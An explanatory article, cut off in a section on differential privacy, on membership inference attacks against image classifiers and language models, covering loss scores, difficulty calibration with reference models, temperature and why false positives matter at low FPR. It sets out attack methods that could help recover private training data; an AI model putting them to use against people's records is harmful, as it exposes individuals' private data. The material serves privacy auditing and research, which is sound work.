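# Calibrating membership inference scores with reference models, token frequencies and temperature

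## Membership inference, loss scores and false positives

A membership inference attack is a procedure for deciding whether a machine learning model's training data included a particular example, such as a photograph, a patient's record or a news article. The model under attack is called the target model. Examples in its training data are called members, and all other examples are called non-members. Most attacks compute a numerical membership score from the model's output on the example and classify the example as a member if the score is high enough.

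Membership inference usually relies on the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts an example. Training lowers the loss on members, the examples in the training data, so a low loss is a sign of membership. But any competent model will also have a low loss on easy examples, whether or not it was trained on them. Researchers correct for this by adjusting the score for the example's estimated difficulty, which they call difficulty calibration.

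The consequences of a false positive (a non-member classified as a member) depend on the attacker's purpose. If an attacker wants to know whether somebody's record was in a data set of cancer patients, a false positive leaves the attacker believing something untrue about that person. Attackers also use membership inference to extract training data, by generating a lot of text from a model and picking out the passages it seems to have memorised. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) point out in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that a missed member does little harm in extraction, since the attacker recovers one passage fewer, while false positives directly reduce the value of the extracted data.

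Privacy auditors run membership inference attacks on models to measure how much the models leak. An auditor whose attack flags too many non-members overstates the risk, and Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) argue in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats* that developers then adopt defences that reduce accuracy for little benefit. When a writer or publisher suspects a company of training on their work, a false positive can lead to a false accusation. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that nobody can bound the false positive rate for a large commercial model, because that would require retraining it without the disputed work. The accused company can also show the court that the same attack flags close neighbours of the example that were never in the training data, as Rezaei and Liu (2022)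 describe in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*. Membership inference is also used to look for leaked test questions, as Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) note in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, and a false positive there would cast doubt on a legitimate benchmark result.

### From logits to loss

A classifier produces one number per class for each input. These numbers are its logits, and they can take any value. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials:

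probability of class k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Suppose a model has three classes, and its logits for a picture of a cat are 3 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "ship". The softmax gives "cat" a probability of about 0.84. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label, here −log 0.84, or about 0.17. A probability of 1 would give a loss of 0, and a probability of 0.01 would give a loss of about 4.6.

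Temperature is a number that divides all the logits before the softmax. At a temperature of 2, the probability of "cat" falls to 0.63 and the loss rises to 0.46. At 0.5, the probability is 0.98 and the loss is 0.02. Higher temperatures flatten the probabilities and lower ones sharpen them, but the order of the classes stays the same, so the model's top prediction never changes.

A language model works the same way, with a vocabulary of tokens (words or pieces of words) in place of classes. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss on a document is usually the average loss over its tokens.

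### The loss attack

The simplest attack thresholds this loss. In *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) query the target model once, compute the loss on the example, and call the example a member if its loss is below the model's average training loss, which developers often publish. The raw score is the negative loss, so a higher score means the example is more likely to be a member. It is "raw" because it comes from the target model alone, with no correction for the example's difficulty.

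Yeom and colleagues tried the attack on image classifiers for three standard data sets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in 10 classes) and CIFAR-100 (the same in 100 classes). With equal numbers of members and non-members, it found more than 99% of the members in each data set. Of the images it flagged as members, 50.5% were members on MNIST, 69.4% on CIFAR-10 and 87.4% on CIFAR-100, where guessing would give 50%. An earlier attack that required training hundreds of extra models did only somewhat better on MNIST and CIFAR-10. But an attack can find nearly every member by flagging nearly every image. Jebreel and colleagues calculated from the published figures that this attack flags 97% of non-members on MNIST, 44% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100.

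Overfitting explains much of the difference between data sets. A model overfits when it performs much better on its training data than on new data from the same source. Yeom and colleagues analysed an even cruder attack, which calls an example a member whenever the model classifies it correctly. They proved that this attack's advantage over guessing equals the gap between training and test accuracy. They also proved that leakage can occur without overfitting, by constructing a training procedure that generalises well but still lets anyone with a secret key identify the training examples.

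### Measuring an attack

At a given threshold, an attack's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members it labels as members, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members it labels as members. A looser threshold raises both. Plotting TPR against FPR for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Random guessing gives a diagonal line.

Researchers often summarize the ROC curve with a single number. The area under it, the AUC, equals the chance that a random member scores above a random non-member, so random guessing gives 0.5. Balanced accuracy is the share of correct predictions when half the examples are members, (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2. Yeom's "advantage" is TPR − FPR, which contains the same information as balanced accuracy.

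Carlini and colleagues object that these averages hide whether an attack can confidently identify any members. In their example, one attack identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random on everyone else, while another is right 50.05% of the time on any given user. Both have the same balanced accuracy, but the first seriously breaches some people's privacy and the second is useless. AUC has a similar defect, because more than half of it comes from thresholds at which the attack flags over half of all non-members. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the TPR at a very low FPR, such as 0.1%, at which the attack wrongly flags one non-member in a thousand.

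Even that number is measured over a population, so it can miss a leak that affects one person. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, imagine a "name and shame" model that outputs 1 if one particular person's record was in the training data and 0 otherwise. That person has no privacy, but over a data set of 50,000 records, the TPR of any attack on this model can exceed the FPR by at most 1/50,000, so the model passes the test easily. They would prefer auditors to plant especially vulnerable examples in the training data and measure the attack on those.

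### When members are rare

Someone acting on an accusation wants to know how likely it is to be right. That is the attack's precision, the share of flagged examples that really are members, and it depends on how common members are among the candidates. If p is the proportion of members, then

precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

Laboratory tests usually set p, the share of candidates who are members, at one half, but real candidate pools are rarely so evenly split. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model trained on patients a hospital admitted during an epidemic, where the non-members are everyone else in the city.

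Take 100,000 candidates of whom 1%, or 1,000, are members, and an attack with a TPR of 5%. It correctly flags 50 members whatever happens to the other 99,000 candidates. The precision then depends entirely on the FPR:

| FPR | Non-members flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,950 | 50 / 5,000 = 1% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 50 / 149 ≈ 34% |
| 0.01% | about 10 | 50 / 60 ≈ 83% |

In the first row the TPR equals the FPR, so an example the attack flags as a member is exactly as likely to be one as an example drawn at random from the pool. Even with a threshold fifty times stricter, two in three flagged examples are non-members.

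The odds that a flagged example is a member equal the odds before the attack multiplied by TPR / FPR. If 1% of examples are members, the starting odds are 1 to 99. Jebreel and colleagues require 95% precision, or odds of 19 to 1, before they call an attack reliable, so the TPR would have to be about 1,900 times the FPR. An attack that finds 5% of members could then make roughly one false positive per 38,000 non-members. Many test sets are too small to measure such a low rate.

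An attack can have this problem even when its average scores are good. In an example from Jayaraman and colleagues, an attack at 1% FPR has a near-perfect advantage of 0.98, but with 100 non-members for every member, only about half the candidates it labels as members are members. Banaei and colleagues report the same effect for a much weaker attack on a language model, with a TPR of 3.8% at 1% FPR. Its precision is 79% when half the candidates are members, 17% when 5% are, and 0.8% when 0.2% are. Jebreel and colleagues recomputed published results with 10% members, which is not an extreme assumption, and found that only 16 of 61 combinations of attack and data set reached their 95% standard. Some of the other 45 are missing figures, so they did not necessarily all fail.

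### What the raw loss can and cannot identify

Carlini and colleagues ran the loss attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with standard precautions against overfitting. They used 25,000 images for training and kept another 25,000 as non-members. The model reached 92% accuracy on new images, 8 percentage points below its training accuracy.

The attack's balanced accuracy was about 60%, but its TPR was 0% at 0.1% FPR, and it did no better than chance at any FPR below 20%. Of the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the attack ranks as most likely to be members, only 48% were members, slightly worse than chance. The 1% with the highest loss were all non-members, as the attack predicted.

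The attack identifies non-members well but members badly. Training lowers the loss on nearly every member, so an image with a very high loss is almost certainly a non-member. A low loss is weaker evidence of membership, because a model that classifies 92% of new images correctly will have a tiny loss on many of them. Recognising some non-members is enough to produce a respectable average accuracy. For example, an attack that correctly ruled out one non-member in five and called everything else a member would also score 60%.

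The loss attack also performed poorly at low false positive rates on other models. On a CIFAR-100 classifier, Carlini and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 78% for the attack, but its TPR at 0.1% FPR was 0.0%. On a classifier of shoppers' purchase histories, Jayaraman and colleagues found no loss threshold that met a target of 1% FPR. The lowest target they could meet was 10%.

Banaei and colleagues tested more directly how much of a language model's raw loss just reflects a document's difficulty. They paired documents of similar length and difficulty from the same source, randomly chose one from each pair for the training data, and repeated a late stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open language model. On documents that the model saw once, the raw loss had an AUC of 0.519, barely above the 0.5 expected from chance.

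### Three meanings of "calibration"

The literature on membership inference attacks uses "calibration" for three different operations. One of them, difficulty calibration, adjusts each example's raw score by an estimate of its difficulty, meaning how high its loss tends to be for models that did not train on it. In *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks*, Watson, Guo and colleagues (2021) do this by subtracting the average score that the example gets from other models trained on similar data. This changes how the attack ranks examples, so it can change the whole ROC curve.

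Confidence calibration, which is unrelated to membership, makes a model's stated probabilities match how often the model is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example that 80 out of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. The paper found that modern networks tend to be overconfident, and that a single temperature, fitted on held-out data, corrects most of this. A model with perfect confidence calibration can and should still have a very low loss on an easy non-member, because its confidence there is justified. Some membership attacks also use temperature, but for a different purpose.

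Calibration can also mean choosing the threshold that yields a desired FPR. Jayaraman and colleagues have the attacker train a stand-in for the target model on similar data. Because the attacker knows the stand-in's members, they can pick the threshold that finds the most members without exceeding the chosen FPR, then apply it to the target. A single threshold doesn't change how examples are ranked, so it selects a point on the ROC curve but cannot improve the curve. This is why no threshold can fix the loss attack's poor performance on CIFAR-10.

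Varying the threshold can have the same effect as calibrating the score. Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for each source of text, for a score that already used a reference model, and the TPR at 1% FPR rose from 3.8% to 16.5%. Aerni and colleagues describe calibrating the threshold "to each sample", which is equivalent to difficulty calibration. Calling an example a member when its loss is below a common threshold plus its own difficulty is the same rule as subtracting the difficulty from the loss and comparing the result with the common threshold.

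## Why correcting for difficulty removes false positives

A simple model with made-up numbers shows how much difficulty calibration can matter at strict thresholds.

### A simple model of the raw score

Suppose the raw score of an example has three parts:

raw score = −difficulty + membership effect + training noise

An example's difficulty is the loss we would expect from a model that wasn't trained on it. The membership effect is how much training on the example raises its score, and it is zero for non-members. Training noise covers everything that changes between training runs, such as the random initial weights and the choice of the other training examples.

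We can assume that difficulty and noise are both normally distributed. As illustrative values, we can give difficulty a standard deviation of 3 across examples, noise a standard deviation of 0.5, and every member a membership effect of 1. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (Dodd, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) analyses the same kind of model in symbols.

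With these numbers, difficulty affects the score far more than membership does. The average member scores 1 point above the average non-member, but a non-member that is a third of a standard deviation easier than average scores as high as the average member. About 37% of non-members score higher than that.

The problem is worse at the top of the ranking. The variances of independent quantities add, so the raw scores of non-members have a standard deviation of √(3² + 0.5²) ≈ 3.04. In a normal distribution, one value in a thousand lies more than 3.09 standard deviations above the mean, so a threshold with a 0.1% FPR has to be 3.09 × 3.04 ≈ 9.4 points above the average non-member. Membership adds only 1 point, so even a member must be extremely easy to reach the threshold. For the non-members above it, easiness accounts for about 97% of their lead over the average non-member, and noise accounts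 for the rest.

### Detection rates before and after calibration

Members' scores have the same spread as non-members' but are centred 1 point higher. The threshold is therefore 3.09 − 1/3.04 ≈ 2.76 standard deviations above the average member, and about 0.3% of members score higher than that. In general,

TPR at 0.1% FPR = Φ(effect / spread − 3.09)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z, and the spread is the standard deviation of the non-members' scores. Tobaben, Ito and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning*, prove the corresponding formula for an attack on a single example, for any FPR and for other distributions besides the normal.

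Now subtract the score that one reference model gives the same example. The reference model did not train on it, so its score is −difficulty plus some noise of its own. The difficulty cancels:

calibrated score = membership effect + target's noise − reference's noise

The spread is now √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71. The effect is 1.41 times the spread, up from 0.33 times, and the TPR is Φ(1.41 − 3.09) ≈ 4.7%. With very many reference models, their noise averages out and only the target's noise of 0.5 remains. The effect is then twice the spread, and the TPR is Φ(2 − 3.09) ≈ 13.8%. *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (Ye, Maddi and colleagues, 2021) describes stronger attacks in general as ones that reduce the attacker's other uncertainties until only membership is uncertain.

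Reference models may capture difficulty only partly, perhaps because the attacker trained them on somewhat different data. Suppose their average score varies only half as much as the true difficulty. Subtracting it then leaves half of each example's difficulty, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Even with very many reference models, the spread is √(1.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.58, and the TPR is 0.7%.

| Score | Spread | Effect / spread | TPR at 0.1% FPR | Best accuracy |
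|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.3% | 57% |
| Many references, half the difficulty removed | 1.58 | 0.63 | 0.7% | 62% |
| One reference | 0.71 | 1.41 | 4.7% | 76% |
| Many references | 0.50 | 2.00 | 13.8% | 84% |

The last column assumes equal numbers of members and non-members. The most accurate threshold is then halfway between the two groups' average scores, and its accuracy is Φ(effect / (2 × spread)).

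In this model, one reference that fully captures difficulty works better than any number of references that capture half of it. The first few references help most, and four would already give a TPR of 9.7%. A single reference can make the scores worse, because it removes the variance of difficulty but doubles the variance of the noise. It helps only if difficulty varies more than noise does.

*Is Difficulty Calibration All We Need?* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024) attributes some of the false positives that remain after calibration to this added noise. If a reference model happens to do badly on a non-member, the subtraction gives that non-member a high score. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports such errors in an attack on GPT-2 XL. At a 10% false positive rate, the false positives were on average about a quarter as long as a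 typical non-member, and the reference model did unusually badly on them.

### The calibrated gap attack

In the Gaussian model, calibration improves both accuracy and the TPR at a strict threshold. On image classifiers, accuracy often stays flat or falls while this TPR improves. Watson and colleagues use a simplified attack, based only on whether each model classifies an example correctly, to explain how this can happen.

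The uncalibrated version, called the gap attack, is the crude attack that Yeom and colleagues analysed. It labels an example a member if the target model classifies it correctly. The calibrated version also requires a reference model to classify the example incorrectly.

Take a target model that classifies 94.6% of its training images and 74.0% of new images correctly, the averages that Watson and colleagues report for CIFAR-10. All the images are new to the reference model, so assume it classifies 74.0% of members and 74.0% of non-members correctly. The result also depends on how often the two models disagree. Suppose that on 1% of members the reference is right and the target is wrong. Suppose also that on 10% of non-members the target is right and the reference is wrong, and on another 10% the reverse. Watson and colleagues observed values of 0–2% for the first quantity and around 8–12%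 for the second. The rest follows by subtraction:

| Target model | Reference model | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 21.6% | 10% |
| Right | Right | 73.0% | 64% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.4% | 16% |
| Wrong | Right | 1.0% | 10% |

The plain gap attack flags the first two rows, which contain 94.6% of members and 74% of non-members. The calibrated attack flags only the first row, with 21.6% of members and 10% of non-members. Balanced accuracy falls from 60.3% to 55.8%, but the ratio of TPR to FPR rises from 1.3 to 2.2. With equal numbers of members and non-members, precision rises from 56% to 68%. The disagreement rates at the ends of Watson and colleagues' ranges produce the same pattern, with balanced accuracy between 54% and 57% and a ratio between 1.7 and 2.8.

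Most of the plain attack's false positives are easy images, which both models classify correctly. The calibrated attack stops flagging them, which lowers the FPR by 64 percentage points. But most members are easy too, so the TPR falls by 73 points. Balanced accuracy therefore falls by half the difference, or 4.5 points. The calibrated attack is still better for somebody who has to rely on a positive result, because the examples it flags are more likely to be members.

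An attacker can also use all four rows as a ranking, from most to least likely to be a member. Setting the threshold below the second row reproduces the plain gap attack and its 60.3% accuracy, so the best accuracy is unchanged. The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.64 because the ranking now separates the first row from the second. Watson and colleagues saw the gap attack's AUC rise from 0.66 to 0.71 in their CIFAR-10 experiment.

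Even the calibrated gap attack has an FPR of 10%, a hundred times the strict standard of 0.1%. A score based on the loss can pick out the most suspicious images within the first row, but this attack can't, because it uses only whether answers are right or wrong.

### What the subtraction throws away

A calibrated loss score loses some information that the gap attack's four-row ranking keeps. Suppose both models have a loss of 0.01 on one image and a loss of 5 on another. Both images get a calibrated score of zero, but the second is very probably a non-member, while the first could be either. *Learning-Based Difficulty Calibration for Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) describes the same overlap between easy members and hard non-members, and concludes that an attack should use both the raw and the calibrated score.

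He and colleagues looked for this effect in a CIFAR-10 classifier by grouping images according to the target model's loss. Among images with a loss below 0.002, calibration moved members to the top of the ranking, as intended. Among images with a loss above 1, which the raw score had correctly ranked as unlikely members, calibration sharply raised the scores of about half of the non-members. Some scores rose above 7, which means the reference models' average loss was more than 7 higher than the target's. Overall, calibration raised the TPR at 0.1% FPR from 0.0% to 1.4% but lowered balanced accuracy from 64.1% to 58.6%.

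If calibration loses accuracy because it discards the raw loss, putting the raw loss back should help. He and colleagues trained a small neural network to combine the raw loss with the calibrated score, in an attack they call RAPID. On the same classifier, RAPID reached a TPR of 5.1% at 0.1% FPR and a balanced accuracy of 69.1%, better than either score alone. Some of that gain comes from averaging the target model's output over several altered copies of each image, which they found helps considerably by itself.

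An attack can also have low accuracy because it rarely guesses. Carlini and colleagues re-ran an older attack by Long and colleagues that uses reference models but considers only unusual examples. In this test, those were the 10% of images least similar to any other. On CIFAR-10, the attack's balanced accuracy was 53.5%, lower than the loss attack's, but it found 2.2% of members at 0.1% FPR.

### Difficulty and the effect of training

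The Gaussian model gives every member the same boost of 1 point. Real examples differ in the size of this boost as well as in difficulty. Carlini and colleagues trained 1,024 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10, so for each image, many models had trained on it and many had not. They plotted histograms of the losses in both groups for four images, chosen to show both kinds of variation.

An image is an "inlier" if its loss is low even for models that did not train on it, and an "outlier" if that loss is high. This is difficulty. An image is easy to fit if its loss becomes very low when a model does train on it, and hard to fit if some loss remains. The four images cover the four combinations:

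| | Inlier | Outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to fit | Low loss either way | High loss without training, very low with it |
| Hard to fit | Fairly low loss without training, and training does not bring it close to zero | High loss without training, and some remains with it |

The easy-to-fit outlier is the best target for an attack. A low loss on that image is strong evidence of membership, because models that did not train on it have a high loss. The same loss on the easy-to-fit inlier is almost no evidence, because models that did not train on that image also have a low loss. A single loss threshold classifies both images the same way. Subtracting the average loss of reference models distinguishes them, but it does not account for how much an image's loss varies between training runs. Some later attacks also model this variation.

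Carlini and colleagues also tested whether unusual examples are easier to detect, by adding 1,000 images from other sources to the CIFAR-10 training data. For each image, they measured the distance between its average score from models trained on it and its average score from models not trained on it, relative to the spread of the scores. This distance was close to zero for ordinary CIFAR-10 images, larger for correctly labelled images from another data set with the same classes, and largest for CIFAR-10 test images that they had given random labels. A model has little chance of predicting a random label unless it has trained on that image.

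For linear regression, there is an exact account of why the membership effect grows with difficulty. Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, show that the expected drop in loss from training on an example is approximately

2 × error² × leverage / (n − p)

Here the error is the distance between the example's label and the value the true relationship predicts, and the leverage measures how unusual the example's features are. There are n training examples, each with p features. Doubling the error quadruples the effect, and an example with no error has almost no effect to detect.

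Their analysis also uses the standard result that training on an example multiplies its loss by a factor below 1. If that factor is 0.81, a loss of 5 falls by 0.95, while a loss of 0.01 falls by only 0.0019. Subtracting a perfect estimate of each example's difficulty would therefore expose the first example as a member but leave the second looking like a non-member.

### Where the Gaussian model is too simple

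The Gaussian model gives every member the same boost, so it predicts that members outnumber non-members even at the top of the raw ranking. With the numbers above, 71% of the top 1% would be members, but Carlini and colleagues found 48% on CIFAR-10. Cross-entropy loss cannot fall below zero, and the easiest images have a loss close to zero even when the model was not trained on them, so membership barely affects their ranking.

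The losses of non-members in image classifiers also have a long upper tail, which a normal distribution does not reproduce. Dodd and colleagues use this tail to explain which members calibration finds. Members and non-members come from the same source, so about as many members would have been in the tail if the model had not trained on them. Training moved them to low losses, where the raw score does not distinguish them from easy non-members. Reference models still have a high loss on them, so comparing the two losses separates these members from the easy non-members.

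Dodd and colleagues tested this on ten classifier architectures and four image data sets. For each target model, they found the loss that only 0.1% of members exceed and measured the share of non-members with a higher loss. This share predicted what percentage of members LiRA would find at 0.1% FPR, with a typical error of 3.6 percentage points. LiRA is the likelihood ratio attack of Carlini and colleagues, a stronger attack that also uses reference models.

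The Gaussian assumption fits language models better than image classifiers. Dodd and colleagues fitted a normal curve to each model's member losses, shifted it to match the non-members' average, and compared it with the actual non-member losses. The largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, which is 0 for a perfect fit, was between 0.05 and 0.07 for five GPT-2 language models and between 0.35 and 0.89 for 37 image classifiers. Training on an example also makes its loss vary considerably less from run to run in image classifiers, but hardly changes the variation in the GPT-2 models.

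Attack results show the same contrast. Carlini and colleagues tested Watson and colleagues' calibration on a small GPT-2 model trained on Wikipedia text. Compared with the raw loss, the calibrated score raised balanced accuracy from 50.0% to 65.4% and the TPR at 0.1% FPR from 0.1% to 1.1%. A Gaussian score with 65.4% accuracy has an effect of 0.79 times its spread, for which the formula above predicts a TPR of 1.1%, matching the measured value. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was about 59% with or without calibration, so the formula predicts a TPR of about 0.4% in both cases. The measured values were 0.0% for the raw loss and 1.3% for the calibrated score.

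## Subtracting the average score of reference models

The most direct way to correct for an example's difficulty is to measure it with other models. The attacker gathers data similar to the target model's training data, trains one or more reference models on it, and scores the example on every model. The calibrated score is

calibrated score = target's score − average of the reference models' scores

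If the raw score is the negative loss, the calibrated score equals the reference models' average loss minus the target's loss. Suppose the target has a loss of 0.10 on one photograph, and three reference models have losses of 0.7, 0.9 and 1.4. Their average is 1.0, so the calibrated score is 0.90. On a second photograph, the target's loss and the reference models' average loss are both 0.05, so the calibrated score is zero. The raw score ranks the second photograph as more likely to be a member, and calibration reverses the order.

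The reference models should be OUT models, which were not trained on the example. If one had been, its loss would be low too, and the subtraction would cancel part of the membership effect along with the example's difficulty.

Long, Bindschaedler and colleagues compared losses in this way in *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models* (2018). They selected the examples whose loss differed most between the target and a set of reference models, and reached high precision even on targets that generalised well. Watson and colleagues later turned the comparison into a correction for any raw score, called difficulty calibration.

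### A separate threshold for each example

In between, Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, derived a very similar rule from probability theory. They assumed that training is partly random, and that the probability of ending up with particular parameters θ is proportional to

exp(−(total loss of θ on the members) / T)

Parameters that fit the training data well are therefore more likely. T is a temperature that controls how random the training is. It is unrelated to the temperature that divides a model's logits. At T = 1, the formula is the Bayesian posterior distribution of the parameters, assuming a uniform prior. As T approaches zero, training always returns the parameters with the lowest loss. Sablayrolles and colleagues associate a small T with stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, when it averages the parameters over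 many steps.

Now take one example z, and let p be the distribution of trained models when z is not in the training data. Adding z multiplies the probability of each θ by exp(−ℓ(θ, z) / T), where ℓ(θ, z) is the loss on z. The probabilities must still sum to 1, so we also divide by the average of this factor over p. The likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the target's parameters are if z is a member, is then

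exp(−ℓ(θ, z) / T) / (average over p of exp(−ℓ(t, z) / T))

Taking logarithms gives

log likelihood ratio = (τ(z) − ℓ(θ, z)) / T

where τ(z) = −T × log(average over p of exp(−ℓ(t, z) / T))

The attacker adds this ratio to the prior log odds of membership. A loss equal to τ(z) is no evidence either way, and a lower loss is evidence of membership. So the optimal attack compares the loss on each example z with a threshold specific to that example, τ(z). This threshold is a typical loss on z for models that did not train on it, so it measures how difficult z is.

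The attacker doesn't know the rest of the training data, so the exact rule averages over every possible training set, which nobody can compute. Sablayrolles and colleagues simplify the rule by assuming that p is about the same whatever the other members are.

In this derivation, the target's parameters matter only through the loss, so an attacker who can inspect the parameters would gain nothing over one who sees only the loss. That conclusion depends on the assumed distribution, which real training may not follow.

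### Why the average is only an approximation

The threshold τ(z) is a "soft minimum" of the reference losses, which lies between their lowest value and their average. Suppose half of the models in p have a loss of 1 on an example and the other half have a loss of 5. The average is 3, but the optimal threshold is 2.80 at T = 10, 1.67 at T = 1 and 1.07 at T = 0.1. Subtracting the average is therefore close to optimal only if the losses vary little compared with T. Otherwise the average is too high a threshold, which inflates the membership scores of examples on which the reference models disagree.

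Lassila, Östman and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks*, went back to the soft minimum. Their attack, BASE, sets T to 1 and estimates τ(z) from the reference models' losses. Since exp(−loss) is the probability a model gives to the correct label, the BASE score has a simple form:

BASE score = log(target's probability / average of the reference models' probabilities)

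Watson and colleagues' score has the same form but uses a geometric mean instead of the ordinary average. A single reference model that gives the correct label a probability near zero lowers the geometric mean sharply but barely affects the ordinary average. Lassila and colleagues report that BASE matches or exceeds the leading attacks that use reference models, while Sablayrolles and colleagues' approximations do worse than those attacks.

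In the 2019 experiments, using a separate threshold for each image was only slightly more accurate than using a single threshold. Sablayrolles and colleagues trained a small network on 15,000 CIFAR-10 images, and 30 reference models on random halves of a pool of 30,000. About 15 of the reference models had trained on any given image, and the researchers chose the loss threshold that best separated those models from the rest. This attack was 77.6% accurate, compared with 77.1% for a single threshold on the raw loss. Even that small difference may overstate the gain, because they fitted the separate thresholds on the same images they tested.

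They found that the estimated thresholds clustered around one value, and suggested that the images were too varied for good estimates. They went back to a single threshold for their tests on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. But they compared the two attacks on CIFAR-10 only by accuracy, which can hide a large improvement at low false positive rates.

### Gains and losses on seven data sets

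Watson and colleagues tested calibration on seven classification data sets, ranging in size from 155 patient records to 1.28 million photographs. They divided each data set into a private and a public part. They trained the target model on half of the private part and used the other half as non-members. The attacker usually trained one reference model on the public part, with the same settings as the target. They repeated the procedure five times with new random splits, or three times for ImageNet.

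They calibrated three raw scores: the negative loss, the negative gradient norm and confidence. The gradient norm measures how strongly the example would change the model's parameters in a further training step, and an attacker needs the parameters to compute it. Confidence is the logarithm of the model's highest class probability, whether or not that class is correct. The table gives the AUC before and after calibration with one reference model.

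| Data set | Loss | Gradient norm | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.542 → 0.648 | 0.513 → 0.579 | 0.501 → 0.553 |
| Hepatitis | 0.514 → 0.558 | 0.515 → 0.553 | 0.513 → 0.525 |
| Adult (census records) | 0.516 → 0.554 | 0.510 → 0.523 | 0.507 → 0.510 |
| MNIST | 0.505 → 0.519 | 0.504 → 0.514 | 0.503 → 0.510 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.676 → 0.731 | 0.678 → 0.787 | 0.629 → 0.635 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.911 → 0.903 | 0.912 → 0.924 | 0.852 → 0.707 |
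| ImageNet | 0.547 → 0.557 | 0.540 → 0.511 | 0.544 → 0.515 |

Calibration raised the AUC in 17 of the 21 cases. Some of the gains were small compared with the variation between repeats, which had a standard deviation of up to 0.034 on Hepatitis. The gains of about 0.1 for the loss on German Credit and the gradient norm on CIFAR-10 were well above this variation.

The gradient norm and the loss did equally well on CIFAR-10 before calibration, but the gradient norm did much better after it. This is hard to reconcile with the theory that the loss contains everything an attacker can use. A single reference model gives only a rough estimate of the optimal threshold, so the result doesn't refute the theory, but the gap was about as wide when ten reference models were averaged (0.796 for the gradient norm and 0.739 for the loss).

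The confidence score got much worse on CIFAR-100 because it ignores the label. The target classified 94% of its training images correctly, but only 37% of new ones. A reference model therefore misclassifies most of the target's members, often with high confidence. The target is also confident about these images, so the two scores cancel, and the calibrated score doesn't reflect that only the target was right.

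Calibration can also help when the target model returns only a class label. The attacker can measure how far an input has to change before the label changes and use that distance as the raw score. Calibrating this score raised the AUC from 0.552 to 0.640 on German Credit and from 0.660 to 0.686 on CIFAR-10, but lowered it slightly on CIFAR-100.

Watson and colleagues' claim that calibration reduces false positives "without a loss in accuracy" holds for most of their tests, but not for the loss score on their two CIFAR data sets. Calibration lowered its accuracy from 0.712 to 0.657 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.911 to 0.829 on CIFAR-100. When they trained the target models on randomly altered copies of the images, a standard precaution against overfitting, calibration raised accuracy from 0.609 to 0.626 on CIFAR-10 and lowered it from 0.785 to 0.765 on CIFAR-100.

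Two later papers repeated the comparison between raw and calibrated loss, and they replicated the improvement in TPR at a low FPR more consistently than the improvement in AUC. He et al. attacked VGG16 image classifiers trained on four data sets and found that calibration lowered the AUC on three of them, with the largest drop on CIFAR-100, from 0.866 to 0.750. But the TPR at 0.1% FPR rose on all four, from at most 0.1% to between 1.2% and 2.0%. *Learning-Based Difficulty Calibration for Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks* reports that calibration lowered the AUC for four of seven targets and raised the TPR at 0.1% FPR for all seven.

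### More reference models and rarer members

Averaging over more reference models reduces the noise in the difficulty estimate but takes more training time. When Watson and colleagues went from one reference model to ten, the AUC of the calibrated loss rose from 0.731 to 0.739 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.648 to 0.668 on German Credit. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at 0.657, so a noisy estimate does not fully explain the loss of accuracy there. *Learning-Based Difficulty Calibration* reports that, for a larger CIFAR-10 model, going from one reference model to ten increased training time from 19 to 189 minutes and the TPR at 1% FPR from 3.3% to 3.7%.

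How the reference models differ also matters. He and colleagues trained one set of models on the same data with different random starting parameters, and another set on different random samples from a larger pool. Using different samples led to better attacks once there were several models. Varying the starting parameters averages out the randomness of training, but it cannot correct for data that happens to contain few examples like the one being tested. In both cases, most of the improvement came from the first two models.

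Watson and colleagues also made members rarer by removing some from the test set. The attacks' accuracy went up, which is misleading because an attack that calls everything a non-member is 90% accurate when 10% of examples are members. Precision went down, but the calibrated attack could still find a few members with high precision, while an attack using the raw loss could not.

### Models with differential privacy

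Differentially private training protects members by limiting how much each example can change the model at each step and adding random noise. The strength of the guarantee depends on a parameter ε. Roughly, including one example can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of exp(ε). That factor is 2.7 at ε = 1, but at ε = 100 it is so large that the guarantee is meaningless in practice.

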